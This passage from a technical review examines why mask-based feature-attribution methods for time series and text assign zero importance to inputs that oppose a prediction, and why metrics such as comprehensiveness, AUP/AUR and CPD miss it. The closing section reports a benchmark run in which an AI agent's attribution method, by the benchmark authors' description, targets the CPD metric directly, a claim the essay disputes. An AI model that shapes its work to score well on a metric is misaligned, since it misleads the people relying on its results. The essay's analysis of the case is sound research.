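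That removes the reduction in penalty that the exchange argument depends on. If TimeX tested its masks on the original model, its replacement values would even make it better to keep D. Where TimeX can't block the model's attention to masked inputs, it replaces them with random draws from a normal distribution fitted to each cell. B, C and D cancel at their real values, but random replacements add noise to the score. Keeping only A would therefore reproduce the score only on average, while keeping all four would reproduce it every time with the same penalty.

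But TimeX tests its masks on a copy of the original model. Queen and colleagues worry that masked series look unlike anything in the training data, so they train the copy further on masked inputs. The copy can learn to compensate for missing information. If A usually comes with a particular value of D, the copy can infer D's effect from A, and the explainer can mask D with little increase in loss.

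Their loss also compares outputs indirectly. For each pair of examples, it measures the distance between the original model's two sets of probabilities, does the same for the copy, and penalises any difference between the two distances. A second loss compares distances between the models' internal representations. Both losses use more than the predicted label. But swapping the two classes in every output of the copy would leave all the output distances unchanged, so the first loss doesn't determine which class an input favours. A complete swap is unlikely, though, because the copy starts with the original model's weights.

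#### Testing on the original model again

The retrained copy creates another way to hide D. *TimeX++* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the masked series can act as a signal that the copy learns to read. For example, the explainer could keep an irrelevant reading whenever blood pressure is reassuring. The copy could then infer from that reading that blood pressure was reassuring, even though the mask had removed the blood pressure itself.

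TimeX++ drops the copy and returns to the original model. To keep the masked series realistic, it first fills the gaps with random noise and then passes the result to a generator network. Liu and colleagues combine the mask penalty with the loss

$$L_{\text{label}}\big(f(x), f(\tilde{x})\big) + \beta\,(L_{\text{distribution}} + L_{\text{distance}}) .$$

The distribution loss makes generated series resemble real ones. The distance loss keeps each generated series close to its noise-filled version.

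The paper describes the classifier as a function that returns a label, and the first term of the objective as a cross-entropy between the original label and the label of the generated series. Taken literally, these descriptions make the objective one-sided, so it favours dropping D even without a penalty for keeping inputs. An implementation that uses the full probabilities wouldn't have this bias.

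The extension by Zheng and colleagues keeps this definition and uses $r = 0.5$ by default for its attribution mode. Its generator receives the complete original series as well as the mask, so a network can again carry D's effect while D's mask value is zero. The distance loss is the main restraint on the generator, much like Enguehard's penalty on replacement values. When Zheng and colleagues removed it, a combined measure of precision and recall fell from 0.891 to 0.194 on one synthetic dataset. The drop shows how much the explanation depends on restraining the generator, though it doesn't prove that the generator was copying.

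The extension also has a counterfactual mode with a different objective. The user chooses another class, and the method looks for changes to the series that make the model predict that class, while penalising changes outside the mask. With $r = 0.1$, the mask must also be small.

This mask can include an opposing input because changing that input can be an effective way to change the score. Suppose all four inputs equal 1 and the score is $4x_A + 2x_B + x_C - 3x_D$. To bring the score down to 0 by changing one input, A would have to fall by 1, D rise by 1.33, B fall by 2 or C fall by 4. D needs the second-smallest change because the score responds strongly to increases in D. It would still rank second if it were currently at its replacement value and contributed nothing.

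### Combining both objectives for text

For text, the replacement value is usually a filler token. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, use the padding tokens that language models see at the end of short inputs and learn to ignore. Their method, MaRC, gives each word a mask value and joins the preservation and deletion objectives:

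$$\min_m\; -\log f_c(\tilde{x}) + \log f_c(\tilde{x}') + \alpha \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i m_i\Big)^2 + \Omega .$$

$\tilde{x}$ contains the words the mask keeps, and $\tilde{x}'$ contains the words it removes. The first term raises the class's probability on the kept words, the second lowers it on the removed words, and the third is a sparsity penalty. The last term, $\Omega$, favors masks that select connected passages. The objective does not include the model's original output.

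Joining the objectives fixes the zeros on B and C, but not the zero on D. Applied to the four-input model with a logistic function, and ignoring the two penalties, the first two terms give:

| Kept inputs | Score of kept part | Score of removed part | Sum of the first two terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | −0.68 |
| A, B, C and D | 4 | 0 | −0.68 |
| A, B and C | 7 | −3 | −3.05 |

A mask that keeps only A leaves B and C among the removed words, where they raise the class's score, so moving them into the mask improves the objective. D is better removed, because it lowers the score of whichever part contains it and keeping it would add to the sparsity penalty. If the aim is to find all the supporting evidence, a mask that keeps A, B and C is better than one that keeps only A.

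Brinner and Zarrieß offer two ways to score the class, and with more than two classes, the choice can determine whether an input counts as opposing. The softmax probability depends on the scores of competing classes, while the sigmoid depends only on the class's own score. An input that adds 1 to the explained class's score and 3 to a rival's would usually lower the softmax probability but always raise the sigmoid, so a softmax mask would tend to drop it and a sigmoid mask would tend to keep it. On one animal photograph, the softmax mask kept only the head and tail, which distinguish the animal from similar classes. A mask that relied mostly on the sigmoid kept every part that indicated the class, unless that part was strong evidence for another class.

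### Neighbours and interactions

Designs that favour connected masks can keep an opposing input because of its position. Suppose a variable contributes +3, −0.5 and +3 in three consecutive hours. Without a penalty on jumps, the smallest mask that reproduces the total of 5.5 drops the middle hour. If Dynamask's jump penalty is added to an ordinary sparsity penalty, dropping that hour is penalised for both the jump down and the jump back up. Once the weight on jumps exceeds about 0.64 times the weight on sparsity, the mask that reproduces the total with the lowest combined penalty keeps all three hours.

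TimeX and TimeX++ also penalize jumps in the mask. MaRC spreads each word's weight over its neighbours, so an opposing word in the middle of a supporting passage has a fair chance of staying in the mask. Crabbé and van der Schaar switched off their jump penalty for the hospital data, so it couldn't have kept any opposing reading in the mask there.

A mask may also keep a word because neighbouring words change its effect. Brinner and Zarrieß point out that "good" affects a prediction quite differently after "not". In a review that a model classifies as negative, "good" alone would count against the prediction, but "not good" counts for it. Replacing "good" in the full review could therefore lower the negative score, in which case "good" is a supporting input and keeping both words is correct.

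An interaction can also lead a mask to keep an input that does oppose the prediction in the full input. Consider a model with inputs A, B and D and these scores:

| Inputs at their real values | Score |
|---|---|
| A, B and D | 4 |
| A and B | 5 |
| A and D | 4 |
| B and D | 1 |
| A | 2 |
| B | 1 |
| D or none | 0 |

D's contribution is −1, because removing it from the full input raises the score from 4 to 5. But when B is missing, adding D to A raises the score from 2 to 4. The smallest all-or-nothing mask that reproduces the full score keeps A and D. D's high mask value reflects its effect in the masked input, which has the opposite sign to its effect in the full input.

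### Conditions for zeroing and keeping

Several of these conditions can hold at once and pull in different directions.

| Aspect | Favours a zero for an opposing input | Favours keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Output to match | One score, or only the predicted label | Full probabilities over three or more classes |
| Direction of the objective | Rewards a higher score for the predicted class | Matches the original output in both directions |
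| Size of the mask | A charge per kept input, or the smallest size that reproduces the output | A fixed size larger than necessary, or no charge for keeping |
| Preservation or deletion | Deletion that lowers the predicted class's score | Preservation with a generous fixed size |
| Replacement value | Favours the prediction more than the real value does, or copies the real value | Opposes the prediction more than the real value does, or varies at random |
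| Mask values | Fractions that allow an exact trade | All-or-nothing values that leave a mismatch without the input |
| Model that judges the mask | A copy that can learn to compensate for missing inputs | The original model |
| Neighbouring inputs | Also outside the mask, with a charge for jumps | Inside the mask, with a charge for jumps |
| Interactions | None, or the input also lowers the score in the masked input | The input raises the score once other inputs are missing |

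## Is the zero an error, or the answer to a different question?

In the four-input model, an optimiser that gives D a zero has worked correctly, because no other mask has a lower objective. The zero may still be a mistake about the model, depending on what "importance" means.

Importance can mean sufficiency or effect. Under sufficiency, the important inputs are a set that is enough to reproduce the output while all other inputs take their replacement values. D's zero then means only that this particular set reproduces the output without D. Under effect, an input is important if changing it changes the output. Replacing D alone moves the score from 4 to 7, so its zero is false under this meaning.

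### Importance as sufficiency

*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) defines a sufficient reason as a set of inputs whose real values are enough to determine the prediction, and distinguishes three versions by how the other inputs are treated. In a baseline sufficient reason, the others take fixed values. In a probabilistic one, they take random values and the prediction has to hold with high probability. In a robust one, they can take any values in a region around the real input. Learning a preservation mask with fixed replacement values amounts to searching for the baseline version, and Bassan and colleagues warn that this version depends heavily on the values chosen.

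All three versions require only that the predicted class stays the same, which is less than most masks aim for. Several equally small sets can meet this requirement. If any positive score in the four-input model gives the predicted class, then A, B and C are each a sufficient reason on their own. C can be the whole explanation or get a zero, depending on which set the search finds. A zero therefore shows only that C is not needed in that set, which is a much weaker claim than that C is not needed.

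Such sets can still be useful. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) describes them as a direct answer to "what is enough to justify this prediction?" and cites earlier experiments in which explanations of this general kind helped people predict a model's behaviour better than additive scores did. For a patient with 1,536 readings, a short list is also much easier to take in than 1,536 signed scores.

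Formby, Wang and Smith (2026) claim only that their masks identify features sufficient for a prediction, not every feature that contributed to it. In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, they train an image classifier together with a network that generates masks, and fill the masked regions with noise. On lung CT and brain MRI scans, their masks left out some regions that other methods highlighted. They write that it is difficult to tell whether those regions contributed to the prediction.

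Formby and colleagues also suggest comparing the predictions on the masked and unmasked images. If they differ, information outside the mask probably mattered. This is reasonable, but matching predictions don't show that the hidden inputs didn't matter, because their effects may cancel out.

#### The recommendation from critical care

Medical research also supports masks, though for a different reason. In *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) applied 14 explanation methods to a model that predicts, every five minutes, whether a patient will develop circulatory failure within 12 hours. Each seven-day record had 231 variables and 2,016 time steps, or 465,696 cells. Yadav and Subbian recommend Dynamask and Enguehard's ExtremalMask.

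The evidence is a qualitative comparison on two patients, whom Yadav and Subbian chose because their records were complete and contained more than one period of circulatory failure. IG and several other methods produced a separate map for each prediction, and these maps changed a lot between predictions only five minutes apart. The two mask methods produced one map for the whole stay, with smoother scores that tended to rise before or near the start of a failure.

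Smoothness is a weak test of whether an explanation is right about the model. A patient's condition may barely change in five minutes, but if the model relies mostly on the latest reading, an accurate map should still change. Some of the smoothness may also come from Dynamask's optional penalty on jumps. The comparison also didn't test the direction of any input's effect. Yadav and Subbian offer these maps to developers for debugging, not to doctors at the bedside. Their results give some reason to prefer masks for seeing when a model's evidence builds up, but they don't show whether a reading with a zero had an effect.

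#### Enough only while the rest stays hidden

The main weakness of sufficiency is that the model normally sees the whole input. Kelly and Chockler (2025) give an example in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*. A classifier labels a photograph "ladybug", and a small set of its pixels is enough to get the same label. Restoring another 10 or 20 pixels (the paper gives both numbers) changes the label to "adolescent newt", and restoring the whole photograph changes it back.

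Kelly and Chockler's photograph of a washbasin is closer to the problem with D. The model's confidence on the full image was 0.6. They found a set of pixels that was enough to produce the label, and removing that set lost the label, but the model's confidence on the set was about 0.76. To bring the confidence back down to 0.6, they had to add pixels until the explanation covered 82% of the image. The added pixels lowered the confidence as a group, even though the model also labelled them "washbasin" when given them alone. An explanation containing only the set that was enough for the label would have left them out.

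### Importance as effect

Most people who read "importance: 0" will take it to mean that the input made no difference, and the literature on masks supports this interpretation. Crabbé and van der Schaar write that a mask value of 0 indicates that an input is "irrelevant for the black-box prediction". Their hospital experiment likewise assumes that if the readings a mask selects are salient, replacing them should have a big impact on the output. By that standard D is salient, because replacing it has a bigger impact than replacing B or C.

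They also want masks to be parsimonious, selecting no more inputs than necessary to explain a prediction. This is a good reason to leave D off a short list, but not to call it irrelevant.

Knowing about D may be particularly important for doctors. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025) argue in *DeltaSHAP* that clinicians who monitor patients need both the magnitude and the direction of each effect, since a measurement can point to deterioration or to stabilisation. When new measurements arrive, their method divides the change in predicted risk into signed contributions, one per measurement. They criticise two earlier time-series methods, FIT and WinIT, for giving only magnitudes. The criticism applies even more strongly to a mask that gives D a zero, because it omits the magnitude as well.

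Kim and colleagues state this need in their introduction but don't test it with clinicians. Two of them, Kim and Yang, also wrote *TIMING* with Jang, so the two papers aren't independent support for signed scores.

Some evidence comes from clinicians. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) used a recurrent network that predicts death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. They showed 39 nurses and physicians three types of explanation for five synthetic high-risk patients. The first was IG scores. The second was counterfactuals, which show changes to the patient's data that would take the patient out of the high-risk group. The third was rules giving conditions that are enough to keep the patient in that group, such as a lactate above 1.4 together with thresholds for heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen.

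All three types improved clinicians' trust and understanding, and IG had the strongest effect. Nearly half of participants preferred to see several types together. This is modest support for showing effects, but the study didn't include masks or isolate the effect of showing direction. Brown and colleagues rescaled the IG scores around each patient's average score, so an input that raised the risk by less than average would get a negative score.

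Signed scores can also be hard to use. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies of hospital staff. Staff found plots from SHAP, a signed method based on Shapley values, difficult to interpret and preferred concise explanations. This gives a short sufficient set an advantage, regardless of what it leaves out.

Measuring effects one input at a time can also mislead. Suppose a model uses the higher of two lactate readings, and the two are equally high. Replacing either one alone changes nothing, so both have a contribution of zero, even though the prediction depends entirely on the pair. A mask would keep one of them, correctly, because one is enough to preserve the prediction. So a zero contribution doesn't prove that an input is irrelevant either. D's case is simpler because D has a large effect on its own.

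### An invented patient

This example uses an invented patient and model. The model predicts death in hospital by adding up contributions to a score, the log-odds. The logistic function turns this score into a probability, with 0 corresponding to 50%. A patient who is average on every input scores −2, a risk of about 12%. This patient has a high lactate, low urine output, fast breathing and a reassuring blood pressure. The total score is 1, a risk of 73%, so the model predicts death.

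| Reading | Contribution | Mask value | Predicted risk if this reading alone becomes average |
|---|---|---|---|
| High lactate | +3 | 1 | 12% |
| Low urine output | +1.5 | 0 | 38% |
| Fast breathing | +0.5 | 0 | 62% |
| Reassuring blood pressure | −2 | 0 | 95% |

The mask values come from the best preservation mask with a very light sparsity penalty. Lactate alone raises the score from −2 to 1, which reproduces the 73%. The contributions of the other three readings add up to zero, so the mask leaves them all out.

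If a doctor asks which inputs are enough to produce this output, the mask's answer, lactate, is correct. A patient with this lactate and average values for everything else would also get 73%.

The mask is less useful if the doctor asks what would change the prediction, a question that *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) separates from "why this prediction?" An average lactate would bring the risk below 50%, and so would an average urine output. But urine output has a mask value of zero, so the doctor would learn of only the first way to reverse the prediction.

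The doctor also can't tell from the mask what counted against the prediction. The reassuring blood pressure lowers the predicted risk from 95% to 73%. If it fell to average, the risk would jump, which would surprise anyone who had read its zero as "blood pressure doesn't matter to this model".

Finally, the doctor might want to know how much the evidence conflicted. Consider a second invented patient with the same lactate and average values for everything else. The model also gives this patient a risk of 73%, and the best mask is the same. But the first patient has 5 points of evidence for death and 2 against, while the second has 3 for and none against. Since the outputs and masks are identical, nobody could use them to tell the two patients apart.

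### What an author can claim for a zero

If the replacement values are fixed, a learned mask can support the claim that replacing all the zero-scored inputs together left the output close to the original, given the mask values of the other inputs. This claim is about the group, so it doesn't follow that replacing one of those inputs alone would do the same, that the input had no effect, or that it neither supported nor opposed the prediction. For the claim to mean much, a paper also has to report the replacement values and the output on the masked input. The claim means little if a trained network supplied the replacements, since the network may have copied the original values.

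An author should also be careful about calling the kept inputs the smallest sufficient set. In their 2025 paper, Bassan and colleagues proved that finding a smallest baseline sufficient reason is NP-complete for a standard type of neural network, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Even getting reasonably close to the smallest size is hard in general. Gradient descent on a mask usually doesn't guarantee that the set it finds is the smallest or close to it.

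Adding a second requirement doesn't justify a stronger claim about D. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) treats Fong and Vedaldi's preservation objective as an approximate search for a small sufficient set, and warns that such a set can miss important features. It proposes looking for a set that is also necessary, meaning that removing it returns the output to its baseline level. But A passes both tests by itself, because keeping only A gives the full score of 4 and removing only A gives the all-replaced score of 0.

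The same paper defines a stricter condition, super-sufficiency, that does help. A set is super-sufficient if it and every larger set containing it reproduce the output within some tolerance. For any left-out input, the set of all the other inputs must therefore reproduce the output too, so replacing that input alone can't change the output by more than the tolerance, even when the model isn't additive.

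A alone fails this test because adding D lowers the score to 1. With a tolerance of one point, the smallest super-sufficient set in the four-input model is A, B and D. Only C gets a zero, which can correctly be read as meaning that replacing C changes the score by no more than one point.

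## Why do common tests of explanations fail to notice?

A mask should score worse if it gives zero importance to an input with a large effect. But on most of the usual tests, a ranking that leaves D out scores better than one that correctly puts D second.

The tests start by sorting the inputs from most to least important. Researchers usually sort a signed method's scores by absolute value, so a strong opposing input ranks near the top. The same input ranks at the bottom for a mask, because they sort by mask value.

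### What the tests measure

Retained accuracy is the simplest test. The researcher replaces the values of the highest-ranked inputs in each example, often the top 10% or 20%, and counts how often the model still predicts the same class. A lower score is better because replacing important inputs should change the prediction.

DeYoung and colleagues proposed two finer measures in 2020, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which track the predicted class's probability $p$. Let $e$ be the set of highest-ranked inputs and $x \setminus e$ everything else. For a single example, the formulas in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (2021) are

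$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus e), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(e).$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability after removing the top inputs, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those inputs, so lower is better. Researchers average both over many examples.

All of these tests remove many inputs at once, which is still normal practice. For example, Zheng and colleagues (2026) replaced the top 10% of inputs with averages or zeros in one experiment and removed growing shares of the lowest-ranked inputs in another.

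The remaining test needs synthetic data. Researchers generate each time series themselves, so they know which positions contain the information that determines its class. They then check how well an explanation matches those positions.

### Effects that cancel

In the four-input model, A, B, C and D contribute +4, +2, +1 and −3, so A and D have the largest effects. Removing both only moves the score from 4 to 3, because removing D adds back 3 of the 4 points lost by removing A. Removing B and C, which have smaller effects, moves the score from 4 to 1. A test that removes the top two inputs in a ranking therefore finds a bigger change when the ranking wrongly puts B and C first.

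The table also includes a ranking with A and B at the top, which a method would produce if it found the supporting inputs and ignored D. The model is assumed to predict the class whenever the score is positive, and the measures are in points of the score. Converting the scores to probabilities with the logistic function does not change the order of the results.

| Two highest-ranked inputs | Score without them | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Prediction retained? |
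|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 3 | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| B and C | 1 | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| A and B | −2 | 6 | −2 | No |

The correct ranking comes last on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The ranking that ignores D comes first on every measure. Its sufficiency is better than zero, the value for a perfect match, because A and B alone give a score of 6, higher than the real score, and the formula counts the overshoot as an improvement.

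Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also add up to 4 in every row. They always sum to the full score in an additive model that scores 0 when every input is replaced, so good results on both amount to one piece of evidence.

D scores badly on comprehensiveness even when no other input cancels its effect. Removing D alone gives a score of −3, while removing an input that the model ignores gives 0, so a method that ranks D first scores worse than one that ranks an ignored input first. Retained accuracy can't be used to detect D alone either. In a two-class task, removing an opposing input makes the model more confident in the class it already predicts, so the prediction can't flip.

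Taking the absolute value of the change solves the problem for D alone, which then scores 3, but A and D together still score 1.

Jang and colleagues call this a sign-aligning bias and measured it on the hospital data. They ranked IG scores by absolute value and by signed value, and removed the top 10% of points each time. The model kept 97.4% of its predictions with the absolute ranking, but only 85.5% with the signed ranking, which removes supporting inputs first. Lower is better on this test, and the signed ranking beat all three mask methods in that comparison. Both rankings use the same IG scores, so the whole improvement came from moving the opposing inputs to the bottom of the ranking. Jang and colleagues point out that simply setting the negative scores to zero can look like a state-of-the-art method under such tests.

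If the aim is to find evidence for the predicted class, ranking A and B above D is right, and comprehensiveness is a reasonable way to check it. But researchers usually present these results as evidence of faithfulness, meaning that the explanation reflects what the model does. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, lists comprehensiveness as a test of faithfulness and describes it as removing the top features "by attribution magnitude" and measuring the drop in prediction. This procedure is inconsistent because the ranking ignores the direction of a feature's effect, while the score depends on it. D ranks near the top because its effect is large, but removing it raises the prediction and so lowers the score.

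The same survey lists a test for completeness, the property that IG's scores add up to the total change in output. This test doesn't remove any inputs, but it can also miss D, because scores of 4, 0, 0 and 0 have the same total as scores of 4, 2, 1 and −3.

Some tests designed for time series exclude opposing inputs. InterpretTime, used in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025), replaces growing shares of the inputs in order of importance and records how far the predicted class's probability falls. It considers only inputs with positive scores, so an explanation that correctly gives D a score of −3 gets the same result as one that gives it 0, provided they agree about A, B and C.

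### Answer keys without signs

An answer key for synthetic data is a table the same shape as the input, with a 1 in every cell that matters and a 0 elsewhere. To compare a mask with the key, Zheng and colleagues choose a threshold between 0 and 1 and select every input whose mask value is at least that high. Precision is the share of selected inputs that the key marks with a 1, and recall is the share of inputs marked with a 1 that are selected. Integrating each over all thresholds gives the area under precision (AUP) and the area under recall (AUR).

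The key has no signs because it records how the data was generated. Whether an input supports or opposes a prediction depends on the trained model, the class it predicts and the replacement value, none of which exist when the researcher writes the key.

In Switch-Feature, one of the synthetic datasets that Jang and colleagues use, a hidden state determines which of three variables sets the probability of the label "1" at each moment. In one state the relevant variable averages 0.8, which gives a probability of 69%. In another it averages −1, which gives 27%. These readings push the probability in opposite directions, but the key records only that both positions matter.

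A key like this can at least reveal a missing input. Suppose it marks all four inputs of the small model. The mask (1, 1, 1, 0), which misses D, then has an AUP of 1 and an AUR of 0.75. The mask (1, 1, 0, 1), which misses C, has the same scores, even though D's effect is three times as large as C's and goes the other way. Signed scores need converting before the comparison, because −3 is below every threshold between 0 and 1. Taking absolute values allows a signed method to find D, but then getting the sign wrong doesn't lower its AUP or AUR.

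Other synthetic datasets contain no deliberate opposing inputs. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) presents a software package that creates each series by adding a class-specific pattern, such as a pulse or a burst of oscillation, to a noisy background. The key marks the window that contains the pattern. Since nothing in the series is meant to count against its class, a method that misses opposing inputs can still score perfectly. If the background noise resembles the other class's pattern and the model reacts to it, a method that correctly reports this will lose precision.

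Even when researchers know which inputs push a prediction up and which push it down, a test can miss that a mask ignores the second group if it scores the mask only against the first. *AttributionLab* (2023), which tests explanations in a controlled setting, compares methods using a measure derived from the positive part of its ground truth.

Matching the answer key is also weak evidence that an explanation is correct if the model relies on something else. Baer acknowledges this risk, since generating the data can introduce accidental differences between classes that a model learns to use. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) describes a dataset whose answer key failed for a related reason. A model could reach high accuracy from the foreground, the background or both, so nobody could tell in advance which part it had to use.

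### Adding up the changes one at a time

Removing inputs one at a time instead of together does not by itself solve the cancellation problem, because the result also depends on what the researcher records at each step.

AUC Difference, the other test that Papadeas and colleagues used, sorts inputs by the absolute value of their importance, so it does reach D early. It gradually replaces the inputs with values from a typical series of another class and tracks the predicted class's probability. A small area under this deletion curve counts as good, because it means the probability fell quickly. The test then restores the real values in the same order, and this time a large area counts as good. The score is the second area minus the first.

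In the four-input model, with its usual replacement values, the two orders give these scores:

| Order | Scores during deletion | Scores during insertion |
|---|---|---|
| A, D, B, C | 4, 0, 3, 1, 0 | 0, 4, 1, 3, 4 |
| A, B, C, D | 4, 0, −2, −3, 0 | 0, 4, 6, 7, 4 |

The order that puts D last does better in both directions, even though D has the second-largest effect. This happens because the curves measure how low or high the score is, and D moves it the "wrong" way.

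The measure that Jang and colleagues propose, cumulative prediction difference (CPD), adds up the size of every change instead:

$$\mathrm{CPD}(x) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big\lVert f(x_k^{\uparrow}) - f(x_{k+1}^{\uparrow}) \big\rVert_1 .$$

Here $x_k^{\uparrow}$ is the input after removing the $k$ inputs with the highest absolute scores, and $K$ is the total number to remove. The output $f$ is the list of class probabilities, and the double bars denote the sum of their absolute changes. With two classes, this counts every change twice, because one probability falls by as much as the other rises. The worked examples here use a single number, either the score or one class's probability.

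Removing A lowers the score from 4 to 0, and removing D then raises it to 3. These changes of 4 and 3 add up to a CPD of 7. Removing B and C changes the score by 2 and 1, for a CPD of 3, so the better ranking now has the higher CPD. For A and B, which did best on the earlier tests, CPD is 6.

This works for any additive model as long as CPD is computed from the score. Removing an input changes the score by the size of its contribution, whichever other inputs are missing, so CPD is the sum of $|c_i|$ over the removed inputs. CPD is therefore highest when the $K$ inputs with the largest effects are removed, regardless of their signs.

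Cumulative prediction preservation (CPP) does the same from the bottom of the ranking:

$$\mathrm{CPP}(x) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big\lVert f(x_k^{\downarrow}) - f(x_{k+1}^{\downarrow}) \big\rVert_1 ,$$

where $x_k^{\downarrow}$ is the input after removing the $k$ inputs with the lowest absolute scores. Lower is better, since removing unimportant inputs should change little. CPP is the more direct check on a mask's zeros. With $K = 1$, the correct ranking removes C and gets a CPP of 1. The mask (1, 1, 1, 0) removes D and gets a 3.

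Exact zeros can make CPP and CPD depend on how the software breaks ties. The mask (1, 0, 0, 0) gives B, C and D the same importance, so its CPP for $K = 1$ could be 1, 2 or 3, depending on which of them the software removes. CPD has the same problem when $K$ is larger than the number of inputs that the mask keeps.

### What else can raise CPD

In a non-additive model, removing an input changes the prediction by an amount that depends on which inputs the researcher has already removed. For example, suppose a model passes its score through a sigmoid, the logistic function, to get a probability. If four inputs contribute +5, +5, −5 and −5 to the score, the score is 0 and the probability is 50%. All four effects have the same size, so any order is a correct ranking by absolute value.

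| Order of removal | Score after each step | Probability after each step | CPD for one probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5, +5, −5, −5 | −5, −10, −5, 0 | 0.7%, 0.005%, 0.7%, 50% | about 1.0 |
| +5, −5, +5, −5 | −5, 0, −5, 0 | 0.7%, 50%, 0.7%, 50% | about 2.0 |

When the score is −5, removing another supporting input barely changes the probability, which is already close to zero. Removing an opposing input brings the probability back to 50%, where the next removal can have a large effect again. Alternating supporting and opposing inputs therefore doubles CPD without improving the explanation.

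Jang and colleagues warn that alternating positive and negative points can inflate the measure for signed methods, and say such methods shouldn't use signs to manipulate the order. This rule prevents deliberate gaming, but signs can alternate by accident in any ranking that mixes supporting and opposing inputs. In the hospital experiment, IG's CPD was 0.342 when they ranked inputs by absolute value and 0.248 when they ranked them by signed value. Some of that gap presumably reflects opposing inputs with large effects, which the signed ranking removes too late to count. Some of it could come from the curve of the sigmoid, and we can't separate these causes using the two figures alone. Computing CPD from the score before the sigmoid would remove this source of inflation, since both orders in the example would then have a CPD of 20.

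Interactions cause errors in the other direction. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* gives the example of a model that outputs 1 if either of two inputs is active. When both are active, removing one doesn't change the output, so a test that removes inputs in sequence assigns no importance to whichever it removes first. CPD for the pair is 1, and all of it comes from the second removal. A ranking that puts one input in the top $K$ and the other just outside therefore gets no credit for either.

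#### The replacement value

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *Delta-XAI*, tested how much CPD depends on what stands in for a removed reading. They took a recurrent network for the hospital data, used importance scores from one explanation method throughout, and changed only the replacement value. They also measured how unrealistic the altered series had become, using the prediction error of a generative model. CPD is in thousandths:

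| Replacement value | CPD | Out-of-distribution score (higher is less realistic) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 28.12 | 0.840 |
| Average | 14.85 | 0.222 |
| Last earlier measurement | 12.98 | 0.093 |

Replacing readings with zeros more than doubled CPD compared with carrying the last measurement forward, even though the network and the importance scores stayed the same. In earlier results from Jang and colleagues, IG's CPD on the hospital data was also higher with zeros (0.342) than with averages (0.172). CPD values from papers that use different replacements therefore can't be meaningfully compared.

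The values may be higher because zero is further from the patient's real reading. A contribution is always relative to a replacement, so in that case a larger change is correct. Or the model may be reacting to a series unlike anything in its training data. Kim and colleagues emphasise the second reason, and the out-of-distribution scores are consistent with it, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. *AttributionLab*, where the right answers are known, provides more direct evidence. When the replacement was a value absent from the network's training data, removal-based rankings of explanation methods agreed much less with the rankings based on those answers.

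Kim and colleagues recommend carrying the last measurement forward. This keeps the series realistic, but it can hide an opposing input completely. When blood pressure is steady, replacing one reading with the previous one changes nothing, as with Dynamask's moving averages, so neither CPD nor CPP can show that the model relies on that reading.

The choice may also affect which methods score highest. In the *Delta-XAI* experiments with forward filling, two mask methods scored above IG on CPD, although *Delta-XAI* addresses a different task, explaining changes between consecutive predictions.

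#### Order, time and magnitude

Kim and colleagues list three further limits of CPD and CPP. The measures ignore the order of the inputs within the top or bottom $K$, don't account for how an explanation changes as new measurements arrive, and assess only the ranking, not the size of the scores.

The four-input model illustrates the point about order. Removing D before A gives changes of 3 and 4, so CPD is still 7. Kim and colleagues suggest averaging CPD over every cut-off up to $K$:

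$$\mathrm{AUPD} = \frac{1}{2K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big( \mathrm{CPD}_k + \mathrm{CPD}_{k-1} \big) ,$$

where $\mathrm{CPD}_k$ is the value after removing $k$ inputs. With $K = 2$, this gives 3.75 for A then D and 3.25 for D then A, so the better order wins.

To account for changes over time, Kim and colleagues average an input's scores across neighbouring prediction times before ranking. To test magnitudes, they correlate the importance scores with the change in output when they remove each input. This correlation can distinguish scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 from scores of 100, 3, 2 and 1, which CPD can't. None of these additions tests direction, because they take the absolute value of signed scores before the comparison.

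### A high CPD from an AI agent

A benchmark for AI agents provides an unusual test of CPD. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, gave agents the code and data from published machine-learning papers, withheld each paper's own method and results, and asked them to beat the older methods that the paper had used for comparison. One of the five papers was the one that introduced CPD, together with TIMING, a variant of IG. An agent based on GPT-5 tried this task three times, and in one run it beat even TIMING's mean CPD on PAM, the activity-recognition dataset with eight classes:

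| Method | CPD with averages | CPD with zeros | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's method | 0.589 | 0.525 | 0.557 |
| TIMING | 0.463 | 0.602 | 0.533 |
| Ordinary IG | 0.448 | 0.573 | 0.511 |

The agent won with averages and on the mean of the two values. With zeros it did worse than ordinary IG.

Its method applied IG to the gap between the predicted class and the runner-up, averaged the results over eight slightly noisy copies of the input, and smoothed them over time. It then set every negative score to zero, which Garikaparthi and colleagues describe as keeping only the contributions that support the prediction. An opposing input would therefore get the same zero that a mask gives it. The method still had the best average CPD.

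Their claim that this last step "directly optimizes for the CPD metric" is doubtful. If the scores are accurate and the model is additive, moving opposing inputs to the bottom of the ranking can lower CPD but never raise it. Mixing the signs also does better in the sigmoid example.

Setting negative scores to zero may have had no effect. The agent used SmoothGrad-squared, a form of noise averaging that squares the scores before averaging them. Squares are never negative, so if the steps ran in the order the paper gives, there were no negative scores left to set to zero. A strong opposing input would then have kept a high rank but lost its sign. In either case, the final scores didn't show which way each input pushed the prediction.

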